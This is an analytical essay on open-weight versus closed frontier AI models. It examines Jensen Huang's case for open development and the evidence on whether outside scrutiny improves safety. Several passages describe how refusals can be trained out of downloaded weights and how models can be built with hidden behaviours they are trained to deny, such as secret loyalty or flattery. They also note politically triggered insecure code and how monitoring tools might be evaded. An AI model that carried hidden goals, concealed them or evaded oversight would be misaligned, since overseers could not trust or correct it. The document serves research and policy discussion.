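# Open and closed development of frontier AI models, and the comparison with medical research

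## What can be open in an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies that build these models disagree about how much of them to share. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but don't give customers the models themselves. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, puts its strongest models online for anyone to download. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that developing AI safely means developing it openly, and according to press reports in June 2025, he compared this to medical research.

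Judging that claim requires knowing what a developer would open. "Openness" can mean publishing the research behind a model, releasing the model itself, disclosing the developer's findings about its dangers, or giving outside testers access. A developer can do any one of these without doing most of the others.

### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, divides the development of an AI model into stages. Developers first collect training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and sometimes material that contains dangerous knowledge. The next stage is pre-training, in which a program runs the data through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Whenever the output is wrong,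 the program adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers then refine the model in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They also train it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Last, they build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and content processing.

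The benefit to outsiders depends on which of these parts are public. A researcher who has the training data can search it for bias, private information or copyrighted text. If the training code is also public, they can see how the developer processed the data and could in principle rebuild the model. Very few people have the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to rebuild a frontier model, so its data and code are mostly useful for checking the developer's account and applying the methods to smaller models.

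The weights are the finished product. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, examine its inner workings, copy it and fine-tune it without the developer's knowledge. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that they contained 2.8 trillion numbers and took up 1.56 terabytes. He also found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most people who use a very large open-weight model will therefore still do so through someone else's server, though not necessarily the developer's.

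Some safeguards against harmful use are included when a developer releases a model's weights. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, though anyone who has the weights can try to train them away. Filters and monitoring are part of the developer's service, so they aren't included in the download. A developer who plans to release weights therefore has a reason to restrict the training data. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By the company's own figures, the reduction was fairly modest, with the final model solving 81% of the problems in a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

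Access to a service gives an outsider little beyond the model's answers. The developer can still update filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the loss of these powers as the main boundary between closed and open release, because a developer who has published weights cannot regain any of them.

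### Four kinds of openness

A developer can publish its research methods without giving outsiders access to the model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its image-and-text model Flamingo in a 2022 paper, from which readers can learn how to build something similar. But Bengio and colleagues use Flamingo as their example of a fully closed model, one that outsiders cannot interact with at all, even to test it.

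Llama 4 is closer to the reverse case. Meta lets anyone download the weights, but its Llama releases include only the code for running the models, without the code for training them. (DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model and also put the methods through a journal's peer review, so the two can go together.)

A company can disclose risks and test results without releasing a model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights are private, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang cites this as a sign of how little assurance current tests can give.

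Developers can also let outsiders test a model that the public cannot use. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and added the result to its public chart in May 2026.

These four practices give outsiders very different grounds for confidence. Someone who reads Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.6 has to trust that the company ran good tests and reported them fairly. An outside tester can check the finding, but the developer usually chooses the tester and sets the terms. If the weights are downloadable, anyone with the hardware can rerun the test, though they still may not learn what data the model was trained on. So an argument for one practice, such as making companies publish their safety tests, doesn't automatically support another, such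 as releasing weights.

### Degrees of release

Access to the model itself comes in degrees. The scale below and its examples follow Bengio and colleagues, except for the example of OLMo, a model from the research institute Ai2.

| Degree of release | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
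| Access through an API (a connection for other software) | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model without holding its weights | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study and rebuild the model within the licence's limits | BLOOM |
| Fully open | Study, rebuild, alter and share the model freely | OLMo |

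A closed model's weights stay with the developer, as in the top four rows. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not the developer releases anything else. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, open weights let people with the right equipment run a model, while open source lets them build a similar one.

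The usual definition of "open source" AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that also maintains the standard definition for ordinary software. Version 1.0 of the AI definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

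The most disputed part of the definition is that it accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative defends this choice with a medical example in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions. A hospital may be legally allowed to train a model on patient records but not to share them. If it describes the records in enough detail, another hospital can assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Critics who want all the data published answer that without it nobody can fully reproduce or audit the model. The Initiative replies that their rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on shareable data.

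Others find the definition too strict. Slides published by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of organisations that manage open-source software, record the objection that developers have made thousands of variants of Llama without seeing its training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meets the definition. The Llama variants show that weights are enough for changing what a model does. But a safety argument based on inspection also needs at least some knowledge of what went into the model, and the variants don't show that weights are enough to provide it.

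The Linux Foundation's scheme is more fine-grained. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components of a model's development and sort them into three classes, each of which includes the one before:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
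- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and saved copies of the weights from intermediate points in training.

To qualify for a class, a release must also put every required component under a licence that leaves people free to use it. Although BLOOM's makers published a great deal, White and colleagues refuse to call it open because its licence forbids certain uses.

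The Open Source Initiative's definition is pass or fail, and White and colleagues grade a release's completeness only if its licences qualify as open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes both schemes as treating openness as a spectrum, which seems slightly inaccurate. If a company published nearly everything under a licence with one commercial restriction, its release would rank high on a true spectrum but get no class under White and colleagues' scheme.

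### Why most "open-source" models are only open-weight

Most models that companies advertise as open source fail on the data, the training code, the licence, or several of these. When volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition on existing models, OLMo, Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) and three others passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative says these results are not certifications, and the models are now old, but newer models show the same pattern.

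Part of the explanation is legal. A developer may believe that it can lawfully train on a text and still have no right to distribute copies of it. Another part is confusion about licences. White and colleagues point out that open-source licences cover software, whereas weights are closer to data, and report that almost two thirds of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no licence. They also use the term "openwashing" for companies that call their models open while restricting their use. Some companies want to protect their sales, and Kimi is the clearest example.

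### Who releases what

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and parts of the company's infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. The licence, published on the model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets people run, alter and sell the model, with two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

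These conditions will affect hardly any individual researchers. They still put K3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, since some users have to ask permission, and outside even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". He notes that the licence for its earlier K2 model required only the display of the name, so the terms have tightened as the models have improved.

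K3.1 Pro meets both conditions. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as the company's flagship. Moonshot offered it through its own service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, the model was in practice closed, and Moonshot could still have decided against releasing the weights.

DeepSeek's V4 models and the GLM models of Z.AI, another Chinese company, are also open-weight. Z.AI co-wrote the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, who observe that a developer can always open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release. OLMo remains the clearest example of a fully open-source model.

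The strongest American models are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic offer theirs only as a service, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an October 2026 comparison of that model with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Metro Libre also counts Google's models, including Gemini 4 Argon, as proprietary. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones at the start of 2026.

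OpenAI has both open-weight and closed models, so it would be wrong to sort companies into open and closed on this basis. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019, but it has not released the weights of its flagship model.

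## Jensen Huang's case for open development

Huang made the argument on 11 June 2025 in response to a question about jobs, at a press briefing during VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that AI might take over up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*, Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He then attributed three views to Amodei: that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs.

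Huang thought companies should build AI and "advance it safely and responsibly" by working "in the open", rather than developing it "in a dark room" and then telling people it is safe.

Huang objected that one company wanted AI to itself, and that a company working in secret was asking the public for trust. These complaints call for different remedies. If twenty companies each built AI in secret, no single company would control it, but outsiders would have to take their safety claims on faith. Having inspectors watch every step at the only company building AI would let people check its claims, but they would still depend on it completely.

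PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Rebuts Anthropic CEO’s Dire Prediction of AI Taking Jobs* (2025) has another account of the briefing, in which Huang says that if AI really is dangerous, developers should open it to the world so that many people can scrutinize it. Asked whether AI threatens humanity's existence, he answered that it won't if many other AI systems are watching the one that goes rogue. He admitted that little of this monitoring happens yet, and expected falling costs to make it possible. The argument for monitoring doesn't depend on openness, since a company could use its own closed models to monitor one another, but it assumes that the monitors differ enough from the system they watch that they don't all go wrong together.

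Business Insider printed the comparison with medical research as its reporter's paraphrase of Huang. Neither Nolan nor PYMNTS mentions it, and it is unclear from the words they quote which part of medicine Huang had in mind. He may have meant that medical researchers publish their results, or that regulators examine the evidence for a drug before patients can buy it. These practices differ because a regulator can demand data that the public never sees.

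An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Nolan that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. Amodei had called for a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic, so that the public and policymakers would know what the models can do and what risks they pose. He stood by his warnings about jobs.

The reply seems right about who may build AI, since Huang, as quoted, cited no statement by Amodei to support the charge. The two men were closer on secrecy than the exchange suggests. A transparency standard is a form of openness because it would require companies to disclose what they know about their models' dangers, though it wouldn't require them to publish their methods or release their weights.

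### How Huang's subject changed

In June 2025 Huang talked about how companies build AI, but by July 2026 he was talking mostly about whether people could download the finished model.

Kimi K3 prompted the change. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and put the weights online on 27 July. Between those dates, American officials accused the company of copying US technology and talked of sanctions. In an interview with the news site Axios, recounted by The Indian Express, Huang instead called the Chinese models excellent and said that people should use excellent open models. Asked about security, he said that a company can customise such a model and run it inside its own secure environment, and that outside researchers can inspect it for weaknesses. He also raised a new worry that if everyone comes to rely on a single model, the world has "one single point of attack, one single source of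 failure".

The advice about secure environments addresses only part of the security concern. A secure environment keeps a company that runs a Chinese model from leaking its data, but it doesn't protect a hospital from attackers who have downloaded the same model.

On 24 July, in his first post on the social network X, Huang shared an open letter to American policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It was first published with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet, and presents open-weight AI as a similar choice.

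Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories write that open weights let startups and universities build on strong models without paying to train their own, that competition among many developers lowers prices, and that customers avoid lock-in to one supplier. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which American officials had accused Moonshot of doing.

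The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

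The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This last request fits badly with their concession that nobody can recall a model after its release, because rules made in response to a demonstrated harm can only affect later models. Waiting for demonstrated harms works if the early ones are small enough to serve as a warning, but the signatories give no reason to expect that.

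They also don't promise to open anything themselves, which helps explain who signed later. The copy of the letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 names, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI can sign while keeping their strongest models closed, because the letter opposes restrictions on open models and leaves each company free to decide about its own. Anthropic is on neither list. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had backed the letter late and Anthropic hadn't signed.

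Huang's post was milder than his remarks in Paris. In *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him as writing, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." Someone who thinks safe development has to be open shouldn't think the world needs frontier closed models for safety.

Nvidia followed up on 27 July with a second letter, on cybersecurity, again signed by dozens of companies. The signatories warned that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would weaken defenders and concentrate power in a few closed providers. The next day Huang met senators in Washington and told reporters that "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety", as The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* reports. Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said afterwards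 that Huang had made a compelling case. But Warner's reason was that models like Kimi were already out and he doubted that anyone could reverse this, which does not depend on open models being safer.

In September Huang applied openness to safety tools. Nvidia had launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, an open-source system for containing and monitoring AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. About 100 companies supported it, but OpenAI was not among them. Huang told the broadcaster CNBC that OpenAI was welcome to read the code, use any part of it or build its own version, according to Asianet Newsable. This is probably the least controversial kind of openness he has defended, because the code gives attackers no new dangerous ability, although they might study it to learn how to evade monitoring.

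In the same interview he said that "accelerating AI and accelerating AI safety is the same idea", since improvements in ability have also made models more predictable and better grounded. He warned of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and of rules that could "suffocate the industry". But a more predictable model is more useful to anyone who uses it, including someone who means harm, so AI can become more capable without becoming safer.

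By October, Huang's argument was about dependence. On a visit to London, he said that Britain could not rely on "opaque" models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for critical work, and should use open models instead. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*, lists his reasons: trust, regulation, national sovereignty, control and the protection of proprietary information. He said an opaque service was "fine, frankly" for other work. Open weights would help a lot with control and sovereignty, because a ministry can keep running a downloaded model on its own machines whatever the developer decides. They help less with opacity, since a ministry that downloads Kimi K3 still doesn't know what data Moonshot trained it on.

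Huang made a further concession in a written statement to Congress on 1 December. He wrote that the use of both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. So in his latest account, openness alone doesn't make a model safe.

Across these statements, the meaning of "open" shifts from how a model is developed to what is released. A company can develop an open-weight model in the kind of dark room that Huang objected to in Paris. Moonshot built K3 privately, released it without the training data, and made the weights available for download eleven days after launch. Read literally, Huang's 2025 remark counts against Moonshot's way of working too, although in 2026 he became one of the best-known defenders of models like K3.

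### The argument in numbered steps

Huang hasn't set out his case as a formal argument, but his remarks and the July letters together form the following one. Each step relies on a different meaning of openness.

1. Openness brings scrutiny. Outsiders who want to examine how a model behaves need access for testing. If they want to look at its inner workings they need the weights, and to trace a fault to its cause they may need the training data as well.
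2. Scrutiny brings safety. Any kind of openness can help here, provided that somebody acts on what the outsiders find and that the fix reaches the people who are running the model.
3. Secrecy leaves safety claims unchecked. Developers can remedy this by disclosing their test results and letting outsiders repeat the tests. They can do both without releasing weights.
4. A few closed providers are single points of failure. Only released weights help much here, because the customer has to be able to run the model without the provider.
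5. So companies should develop AI in the open.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because "open" changes meaning during the argument. Someone could accept the third or fourth step without believing that developers should release the weights of their most capable models. They could conclude from the third that governments should require disclosure and outside testing, which is close to what Anthropic said Amodei wanted, and from the fourth that the world needs a few good open-weight models as a backup.

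To reach that stronger conclusion, Huang also needs the premise that the benefits of release outweigh the harm people will do with the weights. That premise doesn't follow from the other steps in his argument. The July signatories come closest to supplying it when they say defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

The first two steps rely heavily on the history of open-source software, and the parallel is weaker than the signatories suggest. A programmer can spot a mistake by reading a line of source code, but nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way. Researchers have tools for studying a network's inner workings, but much of the practical work of finding faults consists of giving a model inputs and examining its outputs, and access through a service is often enough for that. The next section examines the evidence on how much outside scrutiny has improved safety.

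The third step is the strongest, because a company that profits from a model is a poor choice as the only judge of its safety. This also applies to developers who release weights, but less so, because outsiders can run their own tests.

### Few providers and single points of failure

The July signatories say that closed AI puts critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but they give no figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are not far behind, so Huang's picture of a world with a single model does not describe the present. The worry makes more sense as one about a possible future, or about individual customers who have built everything around one supplier.

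For such a customer, open weights protect against some failures. When Willison looked at Kimi K3, seven companies were already selling access to it. Suppose a customer can switch between three of them, and each has a 1% chance of being offline on a given day. If their breakdowns are independent, the chance that all three are offline that day is one in a million. The customer also keeps access if Moonshot goes bankrupt or stops serving foreigners, because other companies already have the weights. Companies that host a closed model need the developer's permission, which the developer can withdraw.

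If fifty banks download the same open-weight model and fine-tune it, all fifty may inherit the same hidden flaw, and an attacker who finds it in one has a good chance against the others. Variety among models protects against this, but open weights increase variety only to the extent that developers train different models from scratch, which few can afford to do. Flaws in open-weight models also take longer to repair, because each holder of a downloaded copy has to install the correction, and some never will. A closed developer can correct its service for every customer at once.

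The arithmetic also reverses when the failure is a dangerous model reaching someone who will misuse it. Suppose ten organisations hold such a model privately, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting it reach that person through theft or carelessness. The chance that at least one of them does so is nearly 10% a year, and a single lapse is enough to do the damage. Spreading a model more widely therefore makes it more likely that the wrong person gets it, even though it makes it less likely that everyone loses access. Once the weights are public, an attacker doesn't need to steal them, and the only remaining protection is that the model might not help or that the attacker might lack something else they need.

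Amodei disagrees with Huang on roughly this point. Anthropic declined to sign the July letter, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report from November 2026, gives Amodei's reasons. He disagreed with parts of Huang's statement and argued that increasingly capable open-weight models could create security risks. His main example was biological weapons. He said "sufficiently capable" AI tools could use publicly available materials to spread infectious diseases.

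As reported, the objection applies only to models above some level of ability, so Amodei and Huang could agree about most of the open models that businesses download today. They would still disagree about frontier models and about who decides when a model is capable enough to worry about.

The signatories' reply about defenders is stronger for computer security than for disease. A security team that uses an open model to find a hole in its software can close the hole, sometimes the same day. According to a post by the investor David Sacks, quoted in The Indian Express, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 when the security of its own systems was at stake, after the safeguards on American closed models had blocked its requests. Biological defence is much slower. Even if an open model helped researchers design a vaccine, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute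 it while an outbreak spread.

Huang's concern about concentration also applies to Nvidia. The company dominates the supply of AI chips, as Ingham notes, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia can therefore both make the hardware that runs AI and control the distribution of models. A serious failure at Nvidia would hurt both open and closed developers. Popular open-weight models would survive the loss of Hugging Face because many people have already downloaded copies, but new releases would have to be hosted elsewhere. Anyone who shares Huang's concern therefore has reason to worry about chips and distribution as well as models.

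### Who profits from open and closed models

Huang has been frank about what Nvidia stands to gain. "Free AI should be great for chips," he told Axios, according to The Indian Express. If models cost less, more people will use them, and whoever runs them needs hardware. Open-weight models also spread the demand for chips beyond a handful of large AI developers, as The Straits Times explains. This matters to Nvidia now because some of its largest customers are trying to depend on it less. OpenAI and Google have both invested heavily in designing their own chips, which a startup running a downloaded model is unlikely to do. Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron.

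The closed developers have the opposite interest. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that nobody else can offer without their agreement, and a free model of similar quality puts pressure on their prices. The headline of Hsiao (2026), *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI as report says OpenAI, Anthropic lobby*, cites a report that both companies were lobbying for tighter controls. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's lobbying is hard to reconcile with its signature on the July letter.

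Some companies have interests in both open and closed development. Nvidia sells chips to closed developers too, and Huang told CNBC in September that OpenAI was a great investment. OpenAI has also released open-weight models. Microsoft and Google signed a letter in favour of open weights while selling closed AI services.

WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. People familiar with the decision told Reuters that President Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that link, and Huang has denied that the president pressured the board. If their account is right, the Trump administration regards Huang's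 position on open weights as useful to its own policy. That would help explain the position's influence, but it has no bearing on whether the position is correct.

Some politicians have dismissed Huang solely because of his financial interest. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang and said he didn't consider him an "objective, credible source" on selling chips to China, given how rich Huang was and how much richer he wanted to be. Kennedy's caution is a reasonable response to claims that rest on Huang's word, but it is much less useful against an argument, which can be checked without trusting the person who makes it. Outside scrutiny could make models safer whether or not Nvidia sells more chips as a result, and open weights could help people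 build biological weapons even though Anthropic would lose customers to a free competitor.

Commercial interest should affect how much weight people give to claims they can't check. Huang's claims about open models can mostly be checked, since anyone with the hardware can download one and test its safeguards. Anthropic's warnings about its unreleased models are harder to verify because the company chooses what to disclose and who can test them. The warnings may well be true, but Anthropic would benefit commercially if governments responded by restricting open-weight rivals.

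## Does outside scrutiny make a model safer?

Huang's case for open development depends on outsiders finding faults that the developer missed. For that to make a model safer, outsiders must be able to inspect the model, enough of them must do so, they must find the faults that matter, and the repairs must reach its users. Releasing the weights helps with inspection, but it makes repairs harder to deliver.

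### What weights add to an inspection

Anyone with access to a service can test its model by sending it questions and studying the answers, which researchers call black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends that auditors get at least this level of access. Queries are easy to repeat, the tester doesn't need to understand how the model works, and the answers show how the system would behave in practice.

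Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that testers who can only query a model miss too much. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which to try, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

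Their comparison of levels of access, with a few rows added, comes out roughly like this:

| Task | Service only | Weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and study the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model without the developer's filters | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Read the model's internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model as an experiment | Only as far as the developer allows | Yes | Yes |
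| Repeat a test on exactly the same version years later | Only if the developer keeps it running | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a fault to the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat the original training | No | No | Yes, with enough money |

Internal activity means the numbers that the network's units produce while processing a text. Researchers record these numbers and look for patterns that accompany, for example, a false answer. In a retraining experiment, they train one of two identical copies of a model on extra data, so they can attribute any later difference between the copies to that data.

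Testing a model without filters matters because the download doesn't include them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, rates the safety of the bare model as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the company's separate risk control system is running. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe requests, with some evidence that it was much less safe than another DeepSeek model, V3. These accounts don't really conflict, since a model with moderate safety can still give many harmful answers. Because the model can be downloaded, outsiders could check DeepSeek's rating without asking the company for anything.

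Outside researchers couldn't check how R1 came to behave as it did. DeepSeek did not disclose the model's training data and documented little of its safety training, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025).

### How many people look

The argument that having many reviewers makes a model safer comes from software. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed it up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read a program, any mistake will be easy for one of them to spot.

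A large group of fairly poor reviewers can be more likely to find a fault in a model than a small team of good ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of finding the fault, and they all work independently. The chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.99^*n*, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% for 100 reviewers and more than 99.99% for 1,000.

But *n* is the number of people who look, which can be much smaller than the number who could. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. In 2012 its developers released a version with a mistake, later named Heartbleed, that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords. The faulty code was public, but it took about two years for researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon to find the mistake independently. Thousands of companies relied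 on OpenSSL, and most seem to have assumed that somebody else was checking it.

Models have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. Anyone with a laptop can read source code, but running a frontier model takes a rack of expensive chips. The interpretability company Goodfire built the first public tools for reading R1's internal activity. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* notes that most independent researchers would find a model of R1's size difficult to run. Goodfire published databases of its results so that others could study them without running R1. Kimi K3 is about four times as large as R1. The models that most need close examination may therefore have the fewest people able to examine them.

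AI agents could make up some of the shortage. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model looks for odd behaviour in another and runs experiments to explain it, at a cost of roughly $1 to $2 per complete investigation. A university could afford thousands of these. But repeated runs of the same AI reviewer will probably tend to miss the same things, so they are not equivalent to the same number of independent reviewers.

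Human reviewers share blind spots too. Several groups tested R1 soon after its release. One team found that it blocked none of 50 harmful requests, and the firms Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs also reported serious weaknesses. But *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) points out that most of this work was in English, although R1 is a Chinese model with many Chinese users. More English tests would have revealed little about how it behaves in Chinese.

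Suppose there is a 30% chance that none of the reviewers' methods can detect the fault. The chance that 1,000 reviewers find it falls from almost 100% to 70%, and adding another 100,000 reviewers would not raise it. Copying also lowers the chance. If the 1,000 reviewers all rely on the same ten sets of test questions, and everyone who uses a given set gets the same result, they are equivalent to only ten independent reviewers and have a less than 10% chance of finding the fault.

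One reviewer with an unusual method can be more useful than hundreds who repeat what others have done. This gives open release an advantage, because the developer doesn't choose who examines the model or what they look for. Bengio and colleagues rightly caution that a wider pool of reviewers makes finding flaws more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### What researchers have found in open-weight models

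Earlier testers of R1 had mostly tried to get forbidden answers out of it or asked it about Chinese politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether politics affected the quality of R1's code. The company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. It ran every combination five times, which made 30,250 prompts per model.

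Without a description of who or what the code was for, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. A Western open model did so 16% of the time, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The company calls this an increase of almost 50%, though its own numbers give 43%. CrowdStrike tested each description with only 250 prompts, so the individual figures are rough, and another AI model did most of the grading. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code less secure.

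CrowdStrike needed the weights to run R1 itself and rule out the filters in DeepSeek's app as the cause of the worse code. R1 also refused 45% of the programming requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a full plan for the task, and CrowdStrike could conclude that these refusals came from the model. It could not establish why the code got worse. It guesses that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow Chinese political rules and accidentally taught it to associate certain names with bad things. Testing that guess properly would require the training data.

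R1 had been public for ten months by then and was one of the most closely studied open-weight models in the world. The problem was found faster than Heartbleed was, but companies were using R1 to write software during that time.

The best-known recent success of open-source review began in a similar way in March 2024, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and discovered a backdoor planted by someone who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions, so Freund probably prevented a disaster.

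Nobody caught the xz backdoor by reading the published source, though people often cite the case as proof that open code is safe. The attacker had hidden the working part in test files that humans can't read. Freund started from odd behaviour, as CrowdStrike did, and open code then helped him trace it to its cause. Tracing the cause is much harder with a model, and CrowdStrike did not manage it.

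Tools for reading a model's internal activity are supposed to make that step possible, but two studies from 2026 suggest that they don't yet work well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one of 14 hidden behaviours into each, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time.

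The investigator guessed right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target to continue, and did not read the target's internal activity. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse than the best tools that did neither. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but often made the investigator less successful on harder ones.

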